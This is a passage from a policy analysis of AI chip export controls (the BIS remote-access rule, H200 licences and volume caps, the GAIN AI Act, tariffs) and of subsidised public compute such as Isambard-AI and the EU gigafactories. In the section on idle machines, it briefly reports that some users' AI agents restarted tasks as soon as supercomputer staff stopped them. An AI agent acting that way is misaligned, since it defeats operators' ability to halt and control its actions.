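The rule also brings back a test based on destination, because rented capacity was only part of the problem in South-East Asia. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. BIS will consider how well each country runs its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments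 that tolerate evasion.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia faster than a Malaysian competitor. But it is not exempt from the limit on remote access, so it cannot rent those chips to Chinese customers any more freely than the competitor can.

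According to Holland & Knight, chips for the UAE also need a licence unless only approved organisations are involved. Even this short list resembles the Diffusion Rule's middle group, but with licence decisions instead of a published quota. Under a quota, a country knows how much it can build. Case-by-case review lets BIS respond to what it learns about a buyer, but a Malaysian company can't know in advance whether it will get its chips.

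Finally, BIS tried to make it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. BIS presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip. Factories could previously rebut this presumption by confirming that the finished chip had few enough transistors. The new rule removes that option when the designer is from China or another listed country, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight warn that the rule will also disrupt Israeli chip designers without prior approval, because only designers from Taiwan and certain partner countries, which do not include Israel, can qualify as authorised.

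### Existing tenants and the February deadline

Many data centres were already renting chips to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. Those that provide a "significant" amount must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". BIS issued further guidance on 1 December. VOA reports that the guidance sets the deadline at 17 February 2027 and provides for case-by-case review.

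BIS also reinterpreted the headquarters test of 2023, which requires a licence to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. BIS now says that these words always covered a data centre if such a company was its main remote user, with the use of more than half of its computing power. This older test has no minimum size. Suppose a supplier shipped 400 H100s to a data centre in 2024 without a licence, knowing that a Chinese company would rent 250 of them. The 250 chips come to about 4 million TPP, a third of the new limit, but on BIS's reading the supplier broke the law. BIS tells companies in that position to report themselves.

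Morrison Foerster call such claims about past deals "contestable", and BIS's record supports that view. Its 2009 advice treated computing as a service outside the rules, and in May 2025 it warned about rental to Chinese companies without mentioning that any of it already required a licence. A company that relied on those statements would have a good defence, though it might still want to avoid going to court.

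### May BIS regulate a computing service?

The legal dispute is whether someone who rents a chip remotely counts as its user under export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control the export, reexport and transfer of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that BIS now appears to regulate a service as well, even when a foreign company provides it abroad using chips it already owns.

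Earlier efforts to change the law strengthen this objection. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to computing over a network. He told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the bill, according to WilmerHale. This suggests that BIS thought it needed the extra power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

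The government answers that it is still regulating chips. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", which already required a licence to ship the same chips to the same companies. BIS says that when a data centre starts renting chips to a Chinese company above the limit, the chips pass from a permitted use to a forbidden one. A change of use within a foreign country is a transfer, which BIS has the power to regulate.

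This answer is strongest for new shipments. Export law has long let officials refuse a sale because of how the buyer will use the goods, and selling chips to a new data centre that the supplier knows will serve Chinese tenants is a similar case. The answer is weaker for chips that a foreign operator bought lawfully years ago, when the only change is whose work they run. WilmerHale also note that the 90-day clause does not specify which existing prohibition the new licences would lift.

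The government also produced the rule in an unusual way. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale take as a sign of disagreement between departments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This suggests that BIS, the agency with the most experience of the law, may have had doubts about the rule, though the rule's origin does not make it invalid, since BIS did issue it.

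Opponents may struggle to get a ruling, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the court review that other federal rules face. A foreign operator also has a commercial reason to comply, because it will want to buy the next generation of Nvidia's chips. BIS clearly has the power to refuse a licence for those, even if it cannot control how the operator rents out the old ones.

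## Rationing and pricing scarce chips: quotas, priority for home buyers, tariffs

A government that allows some exports still has to decide who gets the chips when there are too few. It can cap how many foreign buyers receive, give home buyers priority, or tax foreign sales so that sellers earn less from them. American officials and legislators have tried or proposed all three since 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.

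### The H200 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews chips case by case, instead of applying a presumption of denial, if they fall under the ceilings on processing performance and memory speed described earlier and were already on sale in the United States. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

The policy covers only chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, and so does a seller who wants to ship them directly from Taiwan to Shanghai.

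The ceilings don't limit the number of chips, so BIS added a volume cap. China may receive at most half as much of a given chip, measured in TPP, as the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count runs from the first American shipment to the date of the licence application. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a later analysis by the think tank IFP, estimates what this allows. If Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s by the end of 2025, three-quarters of them for use in the United States, the cap is

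2,100,000 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 787,500 chips.

AMD could add about 29,600 MI325Xs. IFP puts the ceiling for both at about a million, to allow for errors in the sales figures. A million chips would give Chinese developers about four times the computing power that China's own factories could produce in 2026.

Because the cap depends on past sales, it is loosest for chips that Americans have largely stopped buying. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 together fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, but the old sales still count in setting the cap. This makes sense as a way to clear old stock, but it does little to protect American buyers from a current shortage.

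The applicant has to certify separately that the exports will not delay any existing or new order from customers in the United States for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It also has to certify that they will not take factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. According to IFP, the wording covers phone processors and gaming chips as well as AI chips, but it may not protect an American company that installs its chips abroad.

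Read literally, the certificate requirement would block almost any sale of newly made H200s while Nvidia has a backlog of American orders. In practice it is easier to satisfy, because BIS has published no method for testing the certificate's claim, and an applicant can get case-by-case review by promising to supply the certificate before the chips are exported.

Finally, an independent laboratory must check that the chips match the specifications in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no stake in the deal. It may test a sample from each batch. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so testing brings them through American customs on their way to China. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that a separate 25% tariff, which took effect on the same day, then presumably applies to them.

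### Does a chip for China cost American buyers a chip?

IFP proposes a test for displacement that BIS could use when it checks the certificate. The test treats chips in a warehouse differently from chips not yet made.

Selling existing stock to China displaces an American purchase if any American customer would have bought the chips at the price offered to China. IFP finds only weak public evidence that such customers exist. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, while customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells. Yet cloud companies had no spare H200s to rent, and the median on-demand rent rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. H200s could be scarce to rent but still unsold at Nvidia because a data center operator with spare space and power would usually rather install Blackwells.

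Price comparisons are also inconclusive. Nvidia reportedly offered H200s to Chinese buyers at about $27,000 each. Online sellers in the United States asked $30,000 to $34,000, but some customers could reportedly get the chip for $17,000 to $19,000. An American start-up might have wanted the Chinese price, but a large cloud company could probably pay less. IFP therefore recommends that BIS ask applicants for their order books and the prices they charge each group of customers.

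For new production, IFP sets three conditions and finds strong evidence for all of them in 2026:

- **Chinese and American orders need at least one of the same inputs.** The H200 and B200 use the same HBM stacks, each eight layers high, so Nvidia can put a given stack in either chip. All the leading American AI chips also share at least some factory capacity with the H200.
- **At least one of the shared inputs is scarce.** Besides the sold-out HBM described earlier, Micron said that it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory, and TSMC's chief executive said that orders for its 3-nanometre wafers were three times its capacity.
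- **The inputs would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.** About three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. In early March 2026, while Nvidia was waiting for China to approve imports, it reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to Rubin chips to meet American demand.

IFP then estimates the cost. An H200 has six stacks of memory and a B200 has eight, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Using each chip's 8-bit speed, in trillions of operations per second, the computing power lost compared with what China gains is

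(75,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979) ≈ 1.7.

This ratio assumes that memory makers cannot produce any extra stacks and that every B200 would have gone to an American customer. If only three-quarters had, in line with America's share of AI computing power, the ratio would fall to about 1.3. If the chips are instead compared by memory speed, which matters more for inference, 75,000 B200s provide only 1.25 times as much as 100,000 H200s. With both changes, the ratio is about 0.9. The evidence therefore supports IFP's claim that new H200s for China reduce the computing power available to American users, but whether those users lose more than China gains depends on how many of the B200s they would have received and how the chips are compared.

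The quantities so far have been modest. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026. At IFP's rate, their memory could have supplied 187,500 B200s, or about 2% of Nvidia's annual output as estimated earlier. The H200s probably put less strain on packaging, because the American company Amkor reportedly did most of that work instead of TSMC.

The trade lawyer Thomas Howell denies that there is a meaningful trade-off. In *Export Controls*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, he argues that the H200 and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin have separate supply chains. TSMC makes the H200 on an older process, the two chips use different versions of TSMC's packaging, and Rubin needs a newer generation of memory. Howell concludes that there is no practical way to shift production from one to the other.

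Howell is right that a finished part for an H200 won't fit in a Rubin. But he doesn't compare the H200 with the B200, which uses the same memory stacks. Even the different parts for the H200 and Rubin can be made on the same machines. TSMC says its advanced processes share 85 to 90% of their tools, and SK Hynix and Micron make the memory layers for both generations of HBM on the same production process. Nvidia's reported switch in March is also hard to reconcile with Howell's conclusion. He also writes that Nvidia gives its newer chips priority for capacity, which would be unnecessary if the H200 did not compete for it.

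In November, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new limits on remote access and exports to South-East Asia could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the limits would not affect revenue because of the backlog for its newest chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She had an interest in reassuring investors, but her answer implies that other customers would buy the chips.

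Howell's argument is more convincing for short production runs. TSMC and the memory makers plan months ahead, so a small batch of H200s may displace few Rubins, and IFP agrees that such displacement takes sustained orders. Howell also objects that governments make worse production decisions than markets do, citing America's regulation of transport and telecommunications before the 1970s. That objection is compatible with IFP's figures.

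### Letting American buyers go first

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, which the Senate included in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, would have given American buyers priority directly. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) sets out how it would have worked. Before selling advanced AI chips to China or any of about two dozen "countries of concern", a company would have had to certify that:

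- it had announced the sale publicly and given Americans a right of first refusal, meaning the chance to buy the chips instead;
- it had no backlog of American requests for those chips;
- it could not reasonably foresee that the sale would cause a backlog in the next 12 months.

Suppose Nvidia agreed to sell 10,000 H200s to a company in Shanghai for $27,000 each. Nvidia would publish a notice, and if American companies took 4,000 of the chips, it could seek a licence for the other 6,000. The bill also had a fair-pricing provision to stop Nvidia from getting round the right by asking Americans for a higher price.

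This would have produced the information that IFP says BIS lacks. Under the H200 rule, the seller certifies that no American customer will have to wait, even though it profits from the export. A public offer would let American customers show whether they want the chips at the Chinese price. But it would mostly help companies that can buy chips outright. The start-up described earlier, which needed 120 chips for two months, would still have to find someone to rent them from.

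Brookings, a Washington think tank, objects that foreign buyers would offer less if they knew an American company could take over the deal at the last minute. Foreign chipmakers would also learn from the public notices what their American rivals were about to sell. And officials could accuse a company in hindsight of failing to foresee a backlog, even if a supplier caused it.

The last objection is serious because the supply of AI chips depends on so many other companies. The backlog conditions could also turn a priority rule into a ban during a long shortage. A company whose American customers were already waiting for the same chip could not sign the certificate, even if none of them wanted the batch on offer.

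Brookings also argues that American companies lack electricity more than chips, and quotes statements by Amazon and Microsoft executives from October 2025. Both companies donate to Brookings, which says that donors do not influence its findings. If the argument were right, the bill would be largely harmless, since companies without the electricity to run more chips would have little reason to use the right of first refusal.

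Howell makes a similar point in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, where he calls the chip shortage "a problem that does not exist". He quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. That forecast was wrong, as memory sold out and chip rents rose in 2026. Howell's other objections have held up better. He expects licensing paperwork to delay deliveries, including those to American customers, and he sees the bill as protectionism because it would apply even to older chips that pose no threat to national security.

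Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence law. Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the best chips should go to American companies. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, then told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign.

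Banks now backs the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also write some of the H200 rule's security requirements into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the committee approved the act by 42 votes to 2 in January. On the day of Huang's hearing, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to this year's defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

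### Who pays a tariff

In 2025, before the Trump administration introduced the tariff, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from AI chips sold in China, which then meant the slower H20. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue, and suggests that Congress examine whether the government has the authority to take the money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a share of export sales looks more like such a tax than a tariff on chips that enter the country for testing does.

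Either charge can fall on the buyer or the seller. Suppose that the supply of chips is fixed and all buyers react to price equally strongly. A government puts a tariff of *t* per cent on buyers who make up a share *m* of the market. The seller's price before tariff falls by *f* per cent, so taxed buyers pay about *t* − *f* per cent more and everyone else pays *f* per cent less. Since the same number of chips has to find buyers, the cut in one group's purchases must equal the rise in the other's:

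*m* × (*t* − *f*) = (1 − *m*) × *f*, which gives *f* = *m* × *t*.

Sellers therefore bear a share of the tariff equal to the taxed buyers' share of the market. The table uses a 25% tariff and the same demand elasticity as earlier, 0.5.

| Who pays the tariff | Seller's price before tariff | Price to taxed buyers | Chips for taxed buyers | Chips for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | down 25% | no change | no change | – |
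| American buyers (75% of the market) | down 19% | up 6% | down 3% | up 9% |
| Chinese buyers (assumed 10% of the market) | down 2.5% | up 22.5% | down 11% | up 1% |

A tariff on every buyer is the reverse of the subsidy discussed earlier, and chip sellers bear all of it. Sellers would also bear most of a general American tariff on AI chips, but it would push some chips to other countries. Chinese buyers bear most of a tariff only on sales to China, and it sends chips elsewhere, as long as the chips have other buyers.

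That condition may not hold for existing H200s. If a Chinese buyer pays $27,000 in total and the tariff is 25% of what Nvidia keeps, Nvidia gets $21,600 and the US Treasury gets $5,400. Nvidia still earns more from this sale than from a large American customer who pays $19,000, so the chip goes to China and Nvidia bears the whole tariff. But an American who offers $24,000 now beats the Chinese buyer, who would have to pay $30,000 in total to match that offer. The tariff in effect gives American buyers priority over a Chinese offer of $27,000 if they will pay more than $21,600.

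The tariff also affects which chips Nvidia makes. Without it, Nvidia earns $4,500 per memory stack on an H200 that has six stacks and sells for $27,000, and it would have to sell a B200 for $36,000 to earn as much per stack. With the tariff, a B200 price of $28,800 is enough. Other costs differ between the two chips, but the tariff clearly makes the H200 a less attractive use of scarce memory. Howell likewise writes that the tariff encourages Nvidia to put American sales first.

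A cap has no such effect on the chips it allows. If Chinese companies want more chips than the cap allows, they bid up the price, and Nvidia keeps the extra money. If the government also imposes a tariff, it takes part of that money. This gives it a financial reason to approve more sales, which is one reason the former officials are uneasy.

### What became of the quota

Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Even so, the approved chips had more than 17 times the computing power that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country like India over three years.

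Many of the licences were for 75,000 chips. Tencent and ByteDance could each buy about that many from Nvidia and the same number from AMD, while the ride-hailing company DiDi could buy 75,000 from AMD and 24,780 from Nvidia. AMD's licences for these three buyers alone cover about 225,000 chips, more than seven times the 29,600 that IFP thought the volume cap would allow. Underestimated sales can't easily explain the gap, because AMD had sold fewer than 122,000 MI325Xs worldwide. Even if all of them had gone to American users, its cap could not have been above 61,000. BIS may have expected only some of the deals to go through, since the cap applies to chips exported rather than to licences. If so, we can't infer much from the published approvals about how many chips could lawfully have been exported.

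The approvals also raised doubts about how BIS had chosen the buyers. The rule excludes military users, yet more than 30% of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). But the Pentagon's list is separate from the one BIS uses to restrict exports, and the Pentagon added three of the four companies to its list only in June, after the approvals. The fourth, Tencent, had been on it since January 2025, before anyone applied to sell it these chips.

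Few of the chips reached their buyers. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) reports that the committee's records, which run to 11 May, show no deliveries of the approved chips. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, spoke of "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026).

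Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, a tenth of the number approved for Nvidia and AMD together. Financial Express (2026) cautions that the number of H200s may be lower because the total includes other Hopper products. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

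About 600,000 more H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of them as sales. At a rent of $3 an hour each, their unused computing time was worth about $43 million a day. Some may have come from the stock that few Americans wanted, but any that Nvidia made in 2026 had used scarce memory without yet giving anyone in either country more computing power.

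The volume cap did not determine how many H200s China received, because Nvidia's deliveries stayed far below it, first due to Beijing's restrictions and then because Nvidia stopped shipping. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Kress announced on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason. The sales had made up only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, and the company has not said whether it will resume them.

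## Giving chosen users subsidised compute

Quotas and tariffs change who gets chips by making some buyers wait or pay more. A government can also pay for computing power and give it to people who would otherwise go without, usually university researchers and small companies. Sastry and colleagues treat this as a way to steer which AI systems people build. The funder can, for example, favour medical research over advertising.

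### Four ways to pay

The most direct way for a government to give chosen users subsidised compute is to own a cluster. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. The grant terms, in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, cover construction and five years of running costs. If the £225 million pays for both and the machine is always busy, a chip-hour costs about £0.94, or $1.20 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. Renting an H100 cost nearly $3 an hour in August 2026. Owning the cluster also protects the government from rising rental prices, but it leaves researchers with old chips once better ones appear.

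The second way is to buy time on somebody else's machines. The European Union has paid for supercomputers at many of its 19 "AI factories", and now wants private consortia to build up to seven much larger "gigafactories". Governments would commit to buying computing time from them, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the partnership through which the EU and other European countries buy supercomputers. Having a guaranteed customer makes it easier for the builders to borrow. ERA Portal Austria (2026) puts public funding at up to €10 billion and expected private investment at €20 billion or more.

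The plan is already running late. In November, EuroHPC JU postponed one of its two tender deadlines to 4 February 2027 because some countries had not finished budgeting for their share (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Operators have about 18 months after selection to open their gigafactories, so few researchers will use one before late 2028.

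Vouchers are quicker, because the user spends them at a data centre that already exists. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small companies up to £400,000 each in credits at approved cloud providers. At $3 per chip-hour, the maximum would rent about 20 chips for a year. In early 2024 the Financial Times reported that at least 17 Chinese cities had promised compute vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. At the Shanghai region's rent of roughly $2 an hour for an H100, that would rent 8 to 16 chips for a year. But a voucher buys less computing time as rents rise.

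India caps the hourly price instead. Its IndiaAI Mission invites cloud companies to bid, asks them to match the lowest price, and pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. By late 2025 it had signed up more than 38,000 chips at an average of about 65 rupees ($0.70) an hour. That average includes weaker chips, so it is not comparable with the $3 for an H100. A cap is harder to maintain in a shortage, when rising rents give providers a reason to keep their newest chips for customers who pay full price.

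| Programme | Size | Who can apply | Price to the user | Use or allocation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | No single cluster; federal agencies and over 25 private partners contribute | US researchers and educators | Free | About 900 teams in two and a half years |
| UK AIRR | 5,448 chips at Bristol, plus a cluster at Cambridge | UK researchers, public bodies and companies | Free, but companies must fund part of their project | About 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users at Bristol in the first year |
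| EU AI factories | 19 sites, with up to 25,000 chips at the largest | Researchers, public bodies and companies in the EU and associated countries | Free to small AI companies; other companies pay for commercial use | Up to 30% of the EU's share of machine time for industry (2025 policy) |
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 38,000 chips (late 2025) | Approved Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies | About $0.70 an hour on average | 4,096 H100s for six months promised to one start-up, Sarvam AI |

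The American programme is the most dependent on goodwill. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes how the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave it a permanent home in September 2026 with a $35 million award over five years. The award pays for coordination, a website and user support, and the grant listing in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* shows that it buys no chips. Partners supply those. The cloud company Voltage Park, for example, promised one million H100 hours, according to NSF, which is equivalent to running 114 chips for a year. At $3 an hour the gift would be worth $3 million, and such gifts cost donors more when chip rental prices rise.

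### Deciding who gets time

Free computing attracts far more requests than a cluster can serve. In the first three months of a British scheme for start-ups, companies submitted over 200 applications for more than 67 million chip-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The Isambard-AI cluster can supply about 48 million a year to all its users. Applicants have little reason to ask for less than they might use, so they need less than the 67 million they requested. The government still has to turn most applicants down, even after doubling the start-ups' share in June.

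A government can spread subsidised chip-hours widely or concentrate them. The UK has mostly spread them. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered about 8 million chip-hours, with each project getting between 50,000 and 1.4 million. India concentrated them by giving Sarvam AI 4,096 chips for six months, which comes to about 18 million chip-hours, more than twice the total in the British call. Small grants work better for a government that wants many scientists to try AI, but one that wants a large national language model has to concentrate the hours much as India did.

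Most programmes use peer review to choose among larger projects. In the British call, applicants reviewed each other's proposals. Each received up to five from a pool other than their own, so giving a low mark could not improve the reviewer's own chances. Applicants who did not send their reviews on time became ineligible for an award. Using applicants as reviewers saves officials from having to find hundreds of experts, but it also lets the people who want to use the machine decide what it is used for.

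Reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but they are much less reliable at ranking two good ones. The British call therefore sorted proposals into three tiers and used a partial lottery. The top tier had first claim on the computing hours, and officials could allocate the rest by a draw among the middle tier. Officials also kept the right to pause any project when an urgent national need arose.

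Careful selection takes time, so the EU's AI factories review larger requests more thoroughly than small ones. According to LUMI, the supercomputing centre in Finland, a newcomer gets a small amount of time within two working days, and an experienced user can get up to 50,000 chip-hours within four working days. Bigger requests go through a fuller, slower evaluation. The start-up described earlier, which wanted 120 chips for two months, would have had to go through this evaluation because it needed about 175,000 chip-hours.

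Giving companies free computing raises a further problem, because it subsidises one competitor and not others. Under the British call, a small company doing industrial research could receive computing worth at most 70% of its project's cost. To get £700,000 of computing, it had to spend £300,000 of its own money. The limit fell to 45% for work closer to market, and medium-sized companies had lower limits than small ones. A company that pays part of the cost is less likely to ask for computing it does not need.

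The government can also ask for something in return. In April 2026 it gave six start-ups up to 1 million chip-hours each on AIRR. According to *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, the UK government obtained a right of first refusal on future investment in several of them. If one of these companies succeeds, taxpayers may share in the profit.

### Does safety research have a reserved share?

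Isambard-AI's grant terms include research on the risks of advanced AI, "particularly AI safety", among the machine's purposes, but set no minimum share of computing time for it. Slides by the University of Bristol (2024) list the government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, among the bodies with a claim on the machine, also without specifying a share. The 2026 open access call had six priority areas, including fusion energy, materials and medical research, but not AI safety. A safety researcher could still apply under AI for scientific discovery, but would have to compete with drug designers, whose work fits that category better.

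Safety researchers can also get dedicated computing and grants of up to £1 million from the Alignment Project, a fund supported by the UK AI Security Institute, other governments, charities and AI companies. Because the fund is separate, it protects safety work from changes in science policy, but some of its money comes from the companies whose models the researchers study.

Reserving a share of a public cluster would be simple. The main objection is that hours would go to waste if too few good projects applied, but the operator can avoid this by releasing unclaimed hours each month. Safety researchers also need more than chips. Many of the most important questions concern the newest commercial models, which researchers can't study on a cluster unless the developer gives them access.

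### Preventing resale and idle machines

A million free chip-hours are worth about $3 million on the rental market. Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, users may run only the project they described and may not lend their accounts. Their employer or university takes legal responsibility for them. The terms also forbid commercial use and require users to share their results, so the start-ups presumably have separate agreements. Users who break the terms can face an investigation, suspension, loss of their remaining hours and action for breach of contract, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

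These rules are easier to enforce on a machine the government owns, because the operator can see which account runs each job. With a voucher, the government relies on the cloud company to notice violations, and the company gets paid no matter who uses the chips. Paying approved providers directly, as the British pilot does, at least stops the recipient from spending the money on something else.

Idle machines probably waste more money than resale does. If Isambard-AI stood idle for a tenth of the year, it would lose computing worth about $14 million at $3 per GPU-hour. Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues (2026), who are on the machine's staff, say in their talk *Agentic Ops* that use rose gradually after the full service opened in summer 2025 and approached capacity only in spring 2026.

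Researchers tend to leave their work until just before a deadline, which creates queues at some times and idle chips at others. The UK gives new users three months to use up to 10,000 chip-hours, and gives larger projects a usage quota over their lifetime. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Frequently Asked Questions*, no job may run for more than 24 hours, so researchers with a long training run have to save its progress and rejoin the queue.

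A supercomputer can be busy and still be used badly. One Isambard-AI user accumulated about a billion small files, and the storage system could not hold any more files, although it still had plenty of space for data. Some users' AI agents restarted tasks as soon as staff stopped them. The centre has more than 100 users for every member of staff, and it is now writing instructions that AI agents can read.

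### What 1,000 chips buy

A thousand chips running for a year provide 8.76 million chip-hours, which cost about $26 million at $3 each. A thousand B300s would cost about $83 million for a year at Nebius's October list price of $9.50 an hour, although a customer of that size could probably get a discount.

The training compute follows from the formula given earlier. For H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation,

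1,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about 60% of the estimate for GPT-4. The table puts other amounts on the same scale, treating every chip as an H100.

| Amount of computing | Chip-hours | Chips for a year | Cost at $3 an hour | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK grant for new users | 10,000 | 1 | $30,000 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Most an EU user can get by the fast route | 50,000 | 6 | $150,000 | 7 × 10²² |
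| Largest grant in the UK's 2026 open call | 1.4 million | 160 | $4.2 million | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 chips for a year | 8.76 million | 1,000 | $26 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Sarvam AI's allocation | 18 million | 2,050 | $54 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model (Epoch AI's estimate) | 350 million | 40,000 | $1.05 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Public clusters the size of Isambard-AI or smaller cannot produce a rival to the leading companies' models. Matching Grok 4's training run would take a thousand H100s 40 years, and would take all of Isambard-AI more than seven. The H200 lease that Anthropic reportedly gave up in November covered nine times as many chips as Isambard-AI has.

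Officials can easily overestimate programmes if they compare them by advertised speed. Isambard-AI's staff say the 5,280 chips in its main section can perform about 21 quintillion 8-bit operations per second. That is twice an H100's ordinary 8-bit speed per chip, so the figure must rely on sparsity, a shortcut that American export rules exclude when measuring chip performance.

A European gigafactory would be much larger. The Council of the EU (2025) gives more than 100,000 advanced chips as an example of the scale. Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months, provided no one else was using them. But Grok 4 dates from 2025. If leading training runs only doubled in size each year, they would be about ten times larger by late 2028, when the first gigafactories may open. Faster chips would make up some of the difference.

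Subsidised compute can do much more for research that needs less of it. A thousand H100s could supply the training compute for AlphaFold 2, the protein program, in three days, although its developers also needed many experiments before the final run. The UK-LLM project used over half a million chip-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026). At $3 an hour, that would cost about $1.5 million. Isambard-AI's users have built language models that support Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, which global companies have little commercial reason to serve. Some safety research takes even less compute, such as the Llama 2 Chat experiment described earlier, which needed a single chip.

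### Do subsidised users only push others out?

Critics object that, in a shortage, subsidised users only take chips from others and push up the price, as in the earlier example of a subsidy under fixed supply. The effect depends on the size of the programme. Isambard-AI's chips equal about 0.06% of Nvidia's estimated annual output. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, taking that many chips off the market would raise the price by little more than 0.1%.

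The gigafactories could noticeably raise chip prices. Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would need 700,000 chips, or about 8% of Nvidia's current annual output. If all of those orders were additional and arrived in one year of fixed supply, prices would rise by about 16%. The real effect should be smaller, since the orders will be spread over several years, output is growing, and some of the private investors would have built data centres anyway. A long-term promise to buy computing time may also lead suppliers to expand, which a one-year voucher cannot do.

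Displacement also depends on whether the chips would otherwise have been in use. A voucher that lets a researcher use idle chips in one of China's underused data centres does not displace another user.

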